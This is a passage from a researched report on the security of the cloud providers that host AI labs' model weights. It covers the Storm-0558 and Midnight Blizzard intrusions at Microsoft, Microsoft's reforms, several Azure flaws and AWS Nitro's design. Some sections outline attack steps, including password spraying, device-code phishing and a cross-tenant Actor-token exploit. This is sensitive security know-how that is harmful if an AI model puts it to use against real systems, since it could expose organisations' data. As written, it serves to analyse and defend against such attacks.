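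A stolen business key would be far more dangerous to a lab whose employees log in through Microsoft, as OpenAI's did in 2024. An intruder could get past OpenAI's rule on multiple approvals, and might also be able to have the weights decrypted if the service that holds the encryption keys trusts the same logins. These controls each work against an ordinary stolen password, but they could all fail together because they rely on the same signature.

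Controls that do not depend on logins would still work. A private network connection would force the intruder to find a way into the lab's network first. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow the copying, but perhaps not by enough. Storm-0558 had about six weeks before Microsoft understood the attack. In that time, an intruder limited to 10 megabits per second could send out about 4.5 terabytes, more than four copies of a 1-terabyte weights file. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, the intruder would have copied less than half of the file.

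Labs could also detect forged tokens the way Microsoft's analysts eventually did, by checking whether each token in use matches a real login. A forger can imitate the signature but leaves no record of a login. This check requires provider logs that cover both logins and token use, with a way to link the two. The Board found that Microsoft's customers lacked that link in 2023 and recommended that all providers supply it.

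## Midnight Blizzard: how Russian intelligence read Microsoft's corporate email

In late November 2023, five months after Microsoft blocked Storm-0558's key, Russian hackers got into the company's email by guessing a password. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The US and British governments identify it as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and blame it for the SolarWinds hack. The hackers took emails that Microsoft had exchanged with customers, some of which contained login details for the customers' systems.

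### From a test account to senior leaders' mailboxes

Nearly everything known about the break-in comes from Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) disclosed it on 19 January, a week after its security team detected it. Six days later, *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (Microsoft, 2024) gave a fuller account.

The hackers tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying. They made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections, so the activity did not stand out. One password worked on an account in an old test tenant that ran no live services. The account did not require a second proof of identity, so the password was enough to log in.

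From the test account, which should not have led anywhere important, the hackers found an old test application that still had wide permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. Applications can have their own permissions, which work without an employee logging in. The hackers took over this application and used it to give themselves access to mailboxes on Exchange Online, the same email service that Storm-0558 had entered with forged tokens.

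The hackers opened what Microsoft called a "very small percentage" of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft employed about 221,000 people at the time, so even one mailbox in a thousand would be more than 200. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

This time Microsoft found the intruders itself, by reviewing email logs of a type it had made available to more customers in 2023. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), dates their removal from the mailboxes to about 13 January. They had been inside for about seven weeks.

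By then, Microsoft's rules required a second login check on any new tenant of this kind, but the company had not applied them to all the systems it had built earlier. It promised to do so even where this disrupted its business, and the clean-up became part of its later security reforms.

### How Microsoft's account changed

On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get further into the company.

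| Subject | Microsoft's account on 19 January | Microsoft's account on 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | Hackers reached some repositories |
| Microsoft's systems | No evidence of access to production systems | Hackers reached some internal systems |
| Customers | No evidence of access to customer environments | No evidence of a compromise of customer-facing systems that Microsoft hosts, but hackers were trying secrets that customers had emailed |
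| AI systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned |

The January statement was probably honest, since Microsoft had been investigating for only a week and qualified its findings with "to date". But customers would have been wrong to stop worrying after reading it, because the hackers still had the information they had read before Microsoft closed the mailboxes. Microsoft's amended SEC filing, *Form 8-K/A* (2024), described the attack as ongoing and warned that further unauthorised access might occur. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to evict the hackers.

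Both filings reported no material effect on Microsoft's operations. This refers to harm to Microsoft's own business, and a breach could badly harm a customer without having a material effect on Microsoft.

### Passwords that customers had emailed

The best documented harm to a customer was a one-second intrusion at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reports, citing department officials, that the hackers found a set of the department's credentials in the stolen emails and used it around January to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account. The officials thought the hackers were checking whether the credentials worked before attempting something larger.

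Microsoft told the department in March. The department then changed all its Microsoft logins, including the exposed ones, and found no sign that the hackers had taken more. *Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account* (Perez, 2024) identifies the platform as Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for public bodies. The hackers used a valid login to enter one customer's area of the platform, which is much less serious than compromising the platform itself.

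A customer's password in an employee's inbox gives a hacker the most direct route from a provider's office network to that customer. The hacker can use it to log in as the customer from anywhere. Reaching the customer through the cloud itself would normally require getting past the barriers around the provider's live systems and then those between tenants. Because the login is genuine, the check for forged tokens that would have exposed Storm-0558 would not flag it.

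Midnight Blizzard had used this kind of route before. Microsoft lists IT service providers among the group's main targets and says the group abuses providers' trusted connections to reach their customers. In February 2024 the group increased some of its activity, including password spraying, by as much as tenfold from January.

The customer can block this route by changing the password, but only if it knows the password has leaked. Microsoft was still notifying customers in late June, more than five months after it found the hackers, and some were learning of the theft for the first time, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024). Microsoft offered them a secure system for reading the stolen messages, and a few suspected the offer was a phishing attempt. Many passwords work until somebody changes them, but a credential that expires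 within an hour would have been useless to the hackers long before Microsoft sent these notices.

### The emergency directive

CISA (2024) announced an emergency directive on 11 April for federal civilian agencies whose correspondence with Microsoft the hackers had taken. The agencies evidently received the directive before the public announcement, because their first progress reports were due on 8 April.

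In CISA's *ED 24-02*, the agency called the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the following steps:

1. Change any password, token or key that the hackers were known or suspected to have obtained, immediately.
2. By 30 April, reset the credentials of the applications involved, shut down any that were no longer useful, and search the login records for misuse.
3. Also by 30 April, work out the full content of the agency's correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and assess what a hacker could do with it.

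The agencies needed Microsoft's help to begin. An agency would often have its own copy of a stolen email, but only Microsoft could tell it which emails the hackers had taken. Microsoft agreed to give the agencies metadata, or identifying details, for each stolen email that contained login secrets, and for all other stolen federal correspondence if a joint investigative task force asked.

CISA had no power to give private companies the same order. It warned that they might also be affected and advised them to contact their Microsoft account team. An AI lab would have needed to do the same search, but without a deadline or CISA checking its progress.

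CISA closed the directive and nine others in January 2026, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*. According to HSToday's *CISA retires ten emergency directives*, CISA judged that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete.

### An ordinary lapse at an unusual company

Storm-0558 relied on a secret that only Microsoft should have held and a mistake in Microsoft's software. Midnight Blizzard instead exploited a guessable password, the lack of multifactor authentication and an application that nobody had removed. Under the shared responsibility model, customers must deal with these weaknesses themselves, and Microsoft had not fully done so in its own tenants.

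A stolen signing key is still more dangerous than stolen email. The Russian hackers got only what people had emailed to Microsoft or what Microsoft's employees had emailed to one another, so a customer that had never emailed a working password could not lose one this way.

But a provider has far more accounts than signing keys. Suppose a company has 10,000 old accounts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having both a guessable password and no second login check. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one account is exposed is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The permissions of the old test application therefore matter more than the password. A company of Microsoft's size should expect attackers to get into an account occasionally, and should make sure that a compromised test account gives access only to test data.

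The theft of the emails was a failure by the provider, Microsoft. Responsibility for the login at Veterans Affairs is more mixed, because Microsoft lost the credentials, but someone had put them in an email and they still worked when the hackers tried them.

### What a provider's staff know about a lab

No public source lists what Microsoft's employees hold about OpenAI, or what Amazon's and Google's hold about Anthropic. The table below is inferred from the work a host does for a very large customer.

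| Information | Why the host would have it | What a thief could do with it | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs of computing clusters and networks | It builds them, often to the lab's requirements | Work out which machines hold weights and how data leaves them | Choose defences that still work when the attacker knows the design |
| Support tickets | Its engineers diagnose the lab's faults | Learn of weaknesses before anyone fixes them; find login tokens in attached logs | Remove secrets from logs before sending them |
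| Credentials | The lab may share them during testing or an urgent repair | Log in as the lab | Never email them, and make them expire quickly |
| Contract terms | Its sales and legal staff negotiate them | Learn when and where new capacity will arrive | Limit who receives the details |
| Names and roles of the lab's staff | It deals with them every day | Impersonate a colleague convincingly | Confirm unusual requests by another route |

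Stolen correspondence could help a thief plan a later attack on the systems that hold the model weights. The weights would not be in anyone's inbox, because a file of a terabyte or more is tens of thousands of times too large to email.

Stolen credentials are the most urgent problem but also the easiest to fix. A lab can replace a password in minutes, whereas moving a cluster or redesigning its network could take months. Security staff's email may be more useful to a patient intelligence service than any single password, because it can reveal which attacks the defenders have noticed and which weaknesses they have decided to fix later.

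OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and agreed within days to take him back, with Microsoft's leaders closely involved. The hackers got in later that month. Microsoft has not named the leaders whose mailboxes they opened, but senior executives' emails from those weeks very probably discussed OpenAI. Such emails would be valuable to a foreign government even without technical information.

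Microsoft also licensed technology from OpenAI, so its source code might have included software for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft did not say which repositories the hackers accessed.

### No sign that either lab was affected

None of these accounts names OpenAI or Anthropic as a victim, and none reports that the hackers reached model weights. Microsoft's January statement about AI systems is the only direct public evidence on whether they did. Microsoft did not define "AI systems", and its silence about them in March could simply mean it had nothing new to report.

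The lack of named victims is weak evidence that the labs were unaffected, because a private company could have received a warning from Microsoft and kept quiet. Microsoft refused to identify the customers it had warned, and Shepparton News noted that the company also gave no figures for affected customers or stolen emails. The publicly known cases are mainly government bodies, including the Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, and several confirmed their involvement when Bloomberg asked. Bloomberg had earlier reported that the hack exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities.

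Anthropic was much less exposed than OpenAI because it did not yet use Azure, so Microsoft's employees had little reason to have its designs or credentials in their email. Emails containing those would have been at Amazon and Google. Today all three companies presumably hold such emails for both labs.

### The group's methods since 2024

Midnight Blizzard has continued to target technology companies. It also targeted Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), though Crouse (2024) cautioned in *Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders' Emails* that the Microsoft and HPE attacks may not be related. In June 2024 the German software company TeamViewer disclosed that the group had breached it through an ordinary employee's account. None of the later reports describes another theft of corporate email from a large cloud provider.

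The group has also found ways around the login check that Microsoft's test account lacked. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks that began in August 2024 on governments, IT companies and others. In July 2026, Microsoft attributed them to part of Midnight Blizzard. The hackers start a login on their own device and send the victim the resulting code, disguised as a meeting number. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real login page and completes the login, which gives the hackers a valid token. They then search the victim's email for words such as "password", "admin" and "secret".

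This method exploits no flaw in Microsoft's software, so customers have to do much of the defence themselves. Microsoft recommends blocking device code logins wherever possible. A lab can do that in its own tenant, but it has to trust its hosts to do the same in theirs.

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) reports a newer campaign by another part of the group. Since May 2026, the hackers have manipulated Wi-Fi in hotels and similar places to send travellers to fake pages, some of which use the same device-code trick. An engineer from an AI lab or its cloud provider could encounter these pages on a business trip. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation.

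Anthropic had also seen the campaign, because the hackers were using Claude. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that they targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats the case as misuse of Claude, and the hackers did not break into Anthropic. In one operation they got into mailboxes at two makers of drone components, then targeted a military drone maker and stole the development software for its vision system. Martin does not say whether the emails helped them get into the drone maker, but the order of the attacks resembles Midnight Blizzard's move from Microsoft's email to Microsoft's customers.

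Another Russian group has shown that stolen correspondence is useful even without a password in it. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how ColdRiver, which US authorities link to Russia's Federal Security Service, copied one American organisation's entire cloud drive and staff directories in late 2025. The group used them to help compromise a second organisation, and has been impersonating people its victims trust. A hacker who had read a host's emails about a lab could likewise pose as the lab's usual support engineer, even after the lab changed its passwords.

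## Microsoft's security reforms and the Azure flaws found since

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) on 2 November 2023, a few weeks before Midnight Blizzard guessed the password to the company's old test account. Microsoft's first plans were fairly general, promising AI-based defences, safer ways of writing software and support for international rules against hacking. In May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, the company reorganised the programme around six areas: logins and secrets, tenants, networks, the systems that build its software, threat detection and the repair of flaws. Nadella told employees to choose security over any conflicting priority, much as Bill Gates had in 2002.

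Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the company's security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and in February 2026 Microsoft (2026) raised the figure to 35,000. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the company's claim that this was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products, whereas it had to after Gates's email. The article accepted, however, that the company seemed sincere about improving.

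Microsoft also tied pay to security. Brad Smith told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on their cybersecurity work. The incentive is modest because senior leaders receive most of their pay in shares. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year to reflect his own responsibility, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million. For other employees, security became part of performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*.

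### Progress by Microsoft's own figures

Several of the reforms address the failures behind the two intrusions. The figures in the table come from Microsoft's progress reports of September 2024, April 2025 and July 2026.

| Earlier failure | What Microsoft reports having done |
|---|---|
| A signing key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Creates, stores and replaces signing keys automatically in specialised hardware |
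| The email system did not check which accounts a key could sign for | Uses one standard library to check about 90 per cent of the login tokens for its own applications |
| Logs did not go back far enough to show how the key was stolen | Keeps security logs from its identity systems for two years |
| A forgotten test application had wide permissions | Removed 1.4 million unused applications, and 5.75 million inactive tenants |
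| The test account had no second login check | Protects 99.97 per cent of "user/device pairs" with login checks that resist phishing |

Moving the keys into hardware is probably the most valuable change. Software can use a key stored this way to sign tokens but ordinarily cannot read it, so a crash dump or a hacked engineer's account should no longer reveal the key. An intruder who controls the signing service might still get it to sign false tokens, but only while they kept that control.

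Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) also reports more than 350 automated detections, over 100 of them added that year, and the removal of public access from more than 732,000 resources. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as near completion and twelve as showing "significant progress". The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If that number has not changed, the other ten were in none of these categories.

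No outside auditor appears to have published a check of these figures. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) maps the work to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, which makes it easier to compare with other companies' work but doesn't verify it. If Microsoft has 500,000 user/device pairs, 0.03 per cent of them is 150. The percentages also depend on what Microsoft counts. Midnight Blizzard needed only one forgotten, unused account, and such an account may have no device and so may not be counted.

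### The 2025 flaw in Microsoft's identity service

In July 2025, 20 months into the reforms, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to act as an administrator in almost any organisation's Microsoft tenant. The flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-55241, was in Entra ID, the identity service that OpenAI's employees used in 2024. Mollema (2025) wrote in *One Token to rule them all* that only Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably unaffected.

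The attack combined two weaknesses. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when talking to one another, and Mollema could request one in his own test tenant. An old interface for managing Entra ID then failed to check which tenant the token came from. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker requests an Actor token in a tenant they control.
2. They use it to build a second token that names a user in the victim's tenant. They need the tenant's identifier, which is public, and the user's internal number, which they can guess by trying many values.
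3. The old interface accepts the token and treats the attacker as that user.
4. If the user is a Global Administrator, the attacker can create accounts, change permissions and grant themselves access to the organisation's Azure resources.

This resembles the missing check behind Storm-0558, but the 2025 flaw was more dangerous to an AI lab. An attacker did not need to steal a key first, and a Global Administrator's powers extend to storage and computing. Nobody has shown that the key from 2016 worked on either.

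A repost of Mollema's account, also titled *One Token to rule them all* (2025), quotes his finding that Actor tokens were exempt from customers' login policies, so no setting could have protected a tenant. iTnews' *Actor auth tokens gave Global Admin access across Azure Entra ID tenants* reported that the attack also bypassed logging. Requests that only read information left no record in the victim's tenant, though changes such as new accounts did.

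The Stack reports that Mollema disclosed the flaw on 14 July, and that Microsoft had a fix running worldwide within three days and added further protections on 6 August. Microsoft published a brief notice on 4 September. It found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, but the limited logging makes this weaker evidence that no one did.

Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative. The criticism is fair, since protecting identities was the first of the six areas and the Board had already described a very similar error. It doesn't show that the reforms had failed, because Microsoft was already retiring the old interface. But measuring how much of the system meets a new standard can leave a dangerous part undetected, and here one neglected interface was enough to expose nearly every tenant.

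### Engineers in China and their digital escorts

In the same month, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department restricted who could handle its sensitive data, so the engineers gave instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who entered the commands.

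The arrangement had existed for nearly a decade. Many escorts had much less technical knowledge than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to be malicious but could not really tell. An approved escort could therefore enter a harmful command for an engineer without recognizing it, and the records would show that the escort had entered it.

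Microsoft replied that its escorts were trained and that it used other safeguards, including reviews of requested changes. Within days it stopped using China-based engineers to support the department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered an outside audit. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had misused the arrangement.

No public source indicates whether engineers in China have supported the machines that run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both labs require two people to approve access to weights, and Microsoft's arrangement shows that such a rule adds little protection if the second person can't understand what they are approving. The case also bears on the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky over hosts' staff, because a count of people authorised to enter commands would have included the escorts but not the engineers who chose the commands.

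### The Foundry flaw of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-85889, a flaw in Azure AI Foundry (also called Microsoft Foundry), which companies use to build and run AI applications. Microsoft sells both OpenAI's models and Claude through Foundry. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) credits the researcher Rémy Marot with finding the flaw. Microsoft had fixed it by the time of the announcement, had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and told customers they did not need to act.

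Microsoft described the flaw as "missing authentication for critical function", meaning that some important part of Foundry carried out requests without checking who had sent them. An attacker who could reach that function over the network could gain privileges they should not have had, without a stolen password or forged token.

The flaw scored 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1 of the system, which Microsoft uses, a flaw can reach 10.0 only if all of the following are true:

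- An attacker can exploit it over a network, without special conditions, a login or help from a user.
- The damage can spread beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw.
- It can seriously harm at least two of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning the secrecy of data, its accuracy and the working of the service.

An earlier flaw in Foundry, from April, also needed no login, but it did not meet the second condition. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32213* (2026) lists it with a score of 9.8 because the damage would have stayed within the flawed component. Microsoft judged that damage from the September flaw could spread, but it did not name the other systems at risk.

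An attacker would most likely have reached customers' projects, because Foundry manages them. A project can contain prompts, uploaded files, instructions for AI agents and the credentials those agents use to reach a company's other systems. If the flawed function served many customers, the attacker might have reached many projects. For a bank or a hospital, such a breach could be worse than the theft of a model's weights.

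An attacker exploiting the flaw would probably have needed further access to reach the model weights. Software that manages a project can send a prompt to a model and return the answer without being able to open the weights file. An attacker who took over that software might therefore be able to use the model for free, or disrupt it, but not copy it. Copying it would also require access to the storage that holds the file or to the machines that load it. Microsoft has not published how it separates those systems from the rest of Foundry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw gave access to them.

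The answer may also differ between the two labs. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment. When Claude first appeared on Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation said it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Azure handling access and billing. If this was still true in September 2026, a flaw in Foundry would have been further from Claude's weights than from OpenAI's. But Anthropic has a contract for a large amount of Azure computing, and it may since have moved some of Claude's work there.

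Microsoft could answer most of these questions by naming the function and stating how long the flaw existed and how far back the company searched for signs of abuse. This would not help attackers, since Microsoft has already fixed the flaw.

Researchers found several other serious flaws in Microsoft's AI services that year. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45499* (2026) describes a flaw, scored 9.9, in Azure OpenAI, the service that sells OpenAI's models. An attacker with a basic login could make the service send requests, possibly to internal systems the attacker could not reach directly. Microsoft told customers in *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* that they did not need to act. In May, Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Foundry agents that customers had published to Microsoft 365. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-70352*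 (2026) records another missing login check that September, in Azure AI Language, which also scored 10.0.

Two functions performed no login check, which is harder to excuse than a subtle error in cryptography. Microsoft has been adding AI services quickly, and an ordinary test that calls each function without a login should catch many such mistakes. There is no public evidence that attackers used any of these flaws.

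### The API Management flaw and the Norwegian energy companies

Two months later, attackers did exploit a flaw in another Azure service, Azure API Management. This gateway checks requests from other programs to an organisation's internal systems and passes them on, so it often stores passwords and keys for those systems.

Equinor, Norway's largest oil and gas company, detected an attack on Tuesday 17 November. *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Norway's energy sector discovered the flaw, with Equinor playing a key role. Microsoft told customers that it had identified the problem on 18 November and closed it the next day. Equinor took until Friday to contain the attack fully. The attack disrupted some internal services but not oil and gas production. Skagerak Energi, an electricity company, reported a separate attack.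 Neither company found any sign of stolen data.

A customer appears to have noticed the attack before Microsoft did, as the State Department did in 2023. Norway's National Security Authority did not know how long attackers had been using the flaw.

The affected customers share some of the responsibility for the stolen credentials. Microsoft told customers that the attackers could reach the gateway's management functions only where the service "was not configured according to documented security best practices". *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the exposed customers had not set up the recommended network protection or had stored secrets in the gateway instead of in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's separate service for storing secrets.

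But Microsoft's wording overstates the customers' part. Their settings determined which of them were affected, but the flaw itself was Microsoft's. The company eventually gave it a severity of 9.8, because an attacker with no login could perform administrative tasks, including managing secrets. Even a customer who ignores advice about network settings can expect the provider to check who is giving administrative commands. CESNET's *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management* also advised exposed customers to replace the Key Vault secrets that their gateway used, so following the storage advice alone may not have been enough.

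Microsoft's fix did not cancel the stolen credentials, so customers had to replace them, as Veterans Affairs had done. The Norwegian authority told all users of the service to assume their secrets were compromised and change them all. Microsoft published instructions for this on 21 November, but Antoniuk notes that they did not explicitly acknowledge the flaw.

The flaw still had no CVE number on 24 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026). Microsoft published one, CVE-2026-139934, on 3 December. According to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026), CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use the next day, and gave federal agencies until 7 December to deal with it. Customers already had notices in their Azure accounts, but security teams that track flaws by CVE number would have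 found nothing about this one for two weeks after the repair.

Many companies put this gateway in front of AI models, and it stores the keys their applications use to access OpenAI's or Anthropic's services. A thief with such a key could run up the company's bill but could not download the model. Neither lab is among the known victims.

### The August thefts from Azure tenants

In August 2026 a seller calling themselves TheHatman offered about 3.6 million employee records from nine large companies, supposedly taken from the companies' Azure tenants. TechRadar's *Millions of stolen records allegedly dumped online by mystery "Hatman" hacker* lists 1.7 million records from McDonald's, 800,000 from Tata Consultancy Services and 425,000 from Vodafone. *3.6M Azure Records Allegedly Stolen From Major Companies* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed a breach.

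With so many customers of one cloud affected at once, a failure at Microsoft might seem the obvious explanation, but the evidence points to the customers' own logins:

- **The seller's account:** TheHatman claimed to have used compromised credentials. Someone who had found a flaw in Azure could have sold it for far more than staff directories.
- **The data:** According to SC Media's *McDonald’s employee records allegedly stolen from Azure* (2026), the McDonald's sample matches an ordinary export from Entra ID. By default, any employee's account can usually read the staff directory, so one stolen password could be enough.
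- **The dates:** TCS said that its records were more than four years old, and Gap also described its data as several years old. This fits a collection of separate thefts better than one recent break-in.

The security company Hudson Rock blamed malicious software that steals saved passwords, arguing that a flaw in Azure would also have exposed many smaller businesses. This argument is weaker than the others, because attackers who exploit a powerful flaw can still be selective, as Storm-0558 was.

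These were therefore probably customer-side failures, although nobody has established how the thief entered each tenant. A headline about data "stolen from Azure" could refer to either these thefts or the API Management case. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes another example, in which attackers used compromised service principals, the accounts that applications use to log in, to search and delete customers' Azure resources. A lab can defend against both kinds of attack with its own controls, but it could not have protected itself from the Entra ID flaw by changing its own settings.

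### What a count of flaws can show

The Hacker News reported that Microsoft patched 974 flaws in its September 2026 update, then a record. That number covers all of Microsoft's software, including Windows, so it is a poor measure of Azure's security. Even a count of Azure flaws alone could rise while Azure was becoming safer.

The number of published flaws can double even as the number left for attackers falls by two-thirds. Suppose a service contains 1,000 flaws and researchers find 10 per cent of them in a year. The provider fixes those 100, leaving 900. Later, better engineering has cut the total to 500, but AI tools now find 40 per cent. The provider fixes those 200, leaving 300.

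AI has probably had a large effect of this kind. Microsoft says it has built an AI system that examines the code, permissions and network of its cloud services together, and that its engineers confirm more than 90 per cent of what the system finds. But attackers can use similar tools, and if those make the remaining flaws easier to find, fewer flaws may not mean fewer break-ins.

The count also depends on disclosure rules, and a provider that published nothing would have a count of zero. In June 2024 Microsoft began publishing CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws that it had already fixed and that needed no action from customers. The Board had asked for this kind of openness. Part of the later rise therefore comes from Microsoft disclosing more.

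The count can also omit the most serious cases. In July 2026 Wiz's *CosmosEscape* disclosed a series of flaws in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's main cloud database. An attacker could have used them to obtain a master secret that opened every database in the service, including Microsoft's own. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft fixes Cosmos DB flaw after data access risk*, reports that the secret also opened databases customers had isolated from the public network. Microsoft assigned no CVE number to these flaws, so the count excludes them. It did assign one to a less far-reaching Cosmos DB flaw that September.

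Wiz belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has an interest in publicising Microsoft's flaws, but Microsoft confirmed that it had fixed this one. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025 and Microsoft made the first repair two days later, according to Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk*. Microsoft took until July 2026 to remove the underlying weakness in every region. Microsoft searched its access logs and found no activity except the researchers'.

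Nadella has said that OpenAI relied on Cosmos DB to run ChatGPT at scale, so the flaw could in principle have exposed users' conversations. No source shows that anyone accessed OpenAI's data. Model weights are unlikely to be kept in this kind of database, which holds many small records. Karl Fosaaen of the security company NetSPI called the flaw "not good", but told Reuters that researchers periodically find such flaws across cloud services, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026).

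For a lab choosing a host, how much one flaw could expose matters more than the number of flaws. On this measure Microsoft's recent record is worrying. The Board had criticised it for letting one key open almost any mailbox, and researchers have since found one weakness that exposed nearly every tenant and another that exposed every Cosmos DB database. Outsiders found both, but Microsoft has less reason to announce flaws its own staff find, which partly explains this pattern. More encouragingly, Microsoft stopped the immediate danger within three days of learning about each of these two flaws, and within about a day in the API Management case, although attackers had already used that flaw.

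## Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud: their designs and their records

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and to Google are each more than twice its commitment to Microsoft, and Amazon also hosts OpenAI's models. No public body has examined Amazon's or Google's security as closely as the Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft's, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies themselves.

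### How Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out

On a conventional cloud server, the provider's management software runs alongside the customers' virtual machines, and an administrator who logs in to it can often read their memory. AWS launched a system called Nitro in 2017 to do without that login. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes its three parts:

- Nitro cards are small computers inside the server that handle storage and networking. They are physically separate from the processor that runs customers' software.
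- A security chip blocks unauthorised changes to the server's firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine.
- A stripped-down hypervisor, Amazon's virtualisation software, divides the server among customers. It has no command line and accepts no remote logins.

AWS promises that nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or open its encrypted disks. Employees maintain the server with a limited set of commands, which AWS checks and logs, and none gives access to the customer's data. AWS has also written these restrictions into its service terms, so breaking them would breach its contracts.

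The design prevents Amazon's engineers from investigating a rare fault on the live server where it appears. They have to reproduce it on separate test hardware with the customer's help. This limitation makes Amazon's promise more believable, because a company that merely told its staff not to look at customers' data would not have it.

The hypervisor also keeps customers apart, and in 2026 AWS proved mathematically that part of it does so. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this part, a small program that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory. The 330,000-line proof covers every possible case within its scope, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. The scope is limited to starting, running and shutting down virtual machines on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the program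 into machine code, work correctly.

### What the outside review examined

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design in early 2023. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims the firm upheld, including that no employee can log in to a server or install software on it directly, and that AWS always logs the use of its maintenance commands.

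The reviewers mostly interviewed Nitro's engineers and read documents that Amazon gave them. Redford and Kuan (2023) did no practical tests and could not guarantee that Amazon had built the system as described, according to *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report. They did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the firmware or the physical security of the data centres.

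In the review, Redford and Kuan concluded that a dishonest administrator could do about as much harm as a minor hardware failure, because the maintenance commands can interrupt a customer's work but cannot reveal it. Each administrator's login expires quickly, and quotas limit how many systems one person can affect.

The review partly supports the participant who cited AWS's design in the dispute over Anthropic's hosts, because it covers access by engineers through Amazon's software. It does not cover the physical attacks that worried Habryka.

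Amazon also writes the software that keeps its employees out. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, Amazon can update critical firmware on the cards while they are in use. The reviewers found that a single dishonest developer could not get a malicious update through the approval process. A group that controlled the whole process, perhaps on the orders of Amazon's management, might still be able to do so.

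### Trainium machines and saved copies

Amazon's promises cover the Trainium machines Anthropic trains Claude on. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no employee can access data customers send to an AI chip, and that this applies to "all Nitro-based instances", including those with Trainium. Amazon includes model weights in the data its staff must be unable to reach.

There is less outside evidence for Trainium. NCC Group finished its review well before Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024, and its report does not cover AI chips. The newer proof of separation between customers is for Graviton5 machines, and AWS has not claimed that it applies to Trainium.

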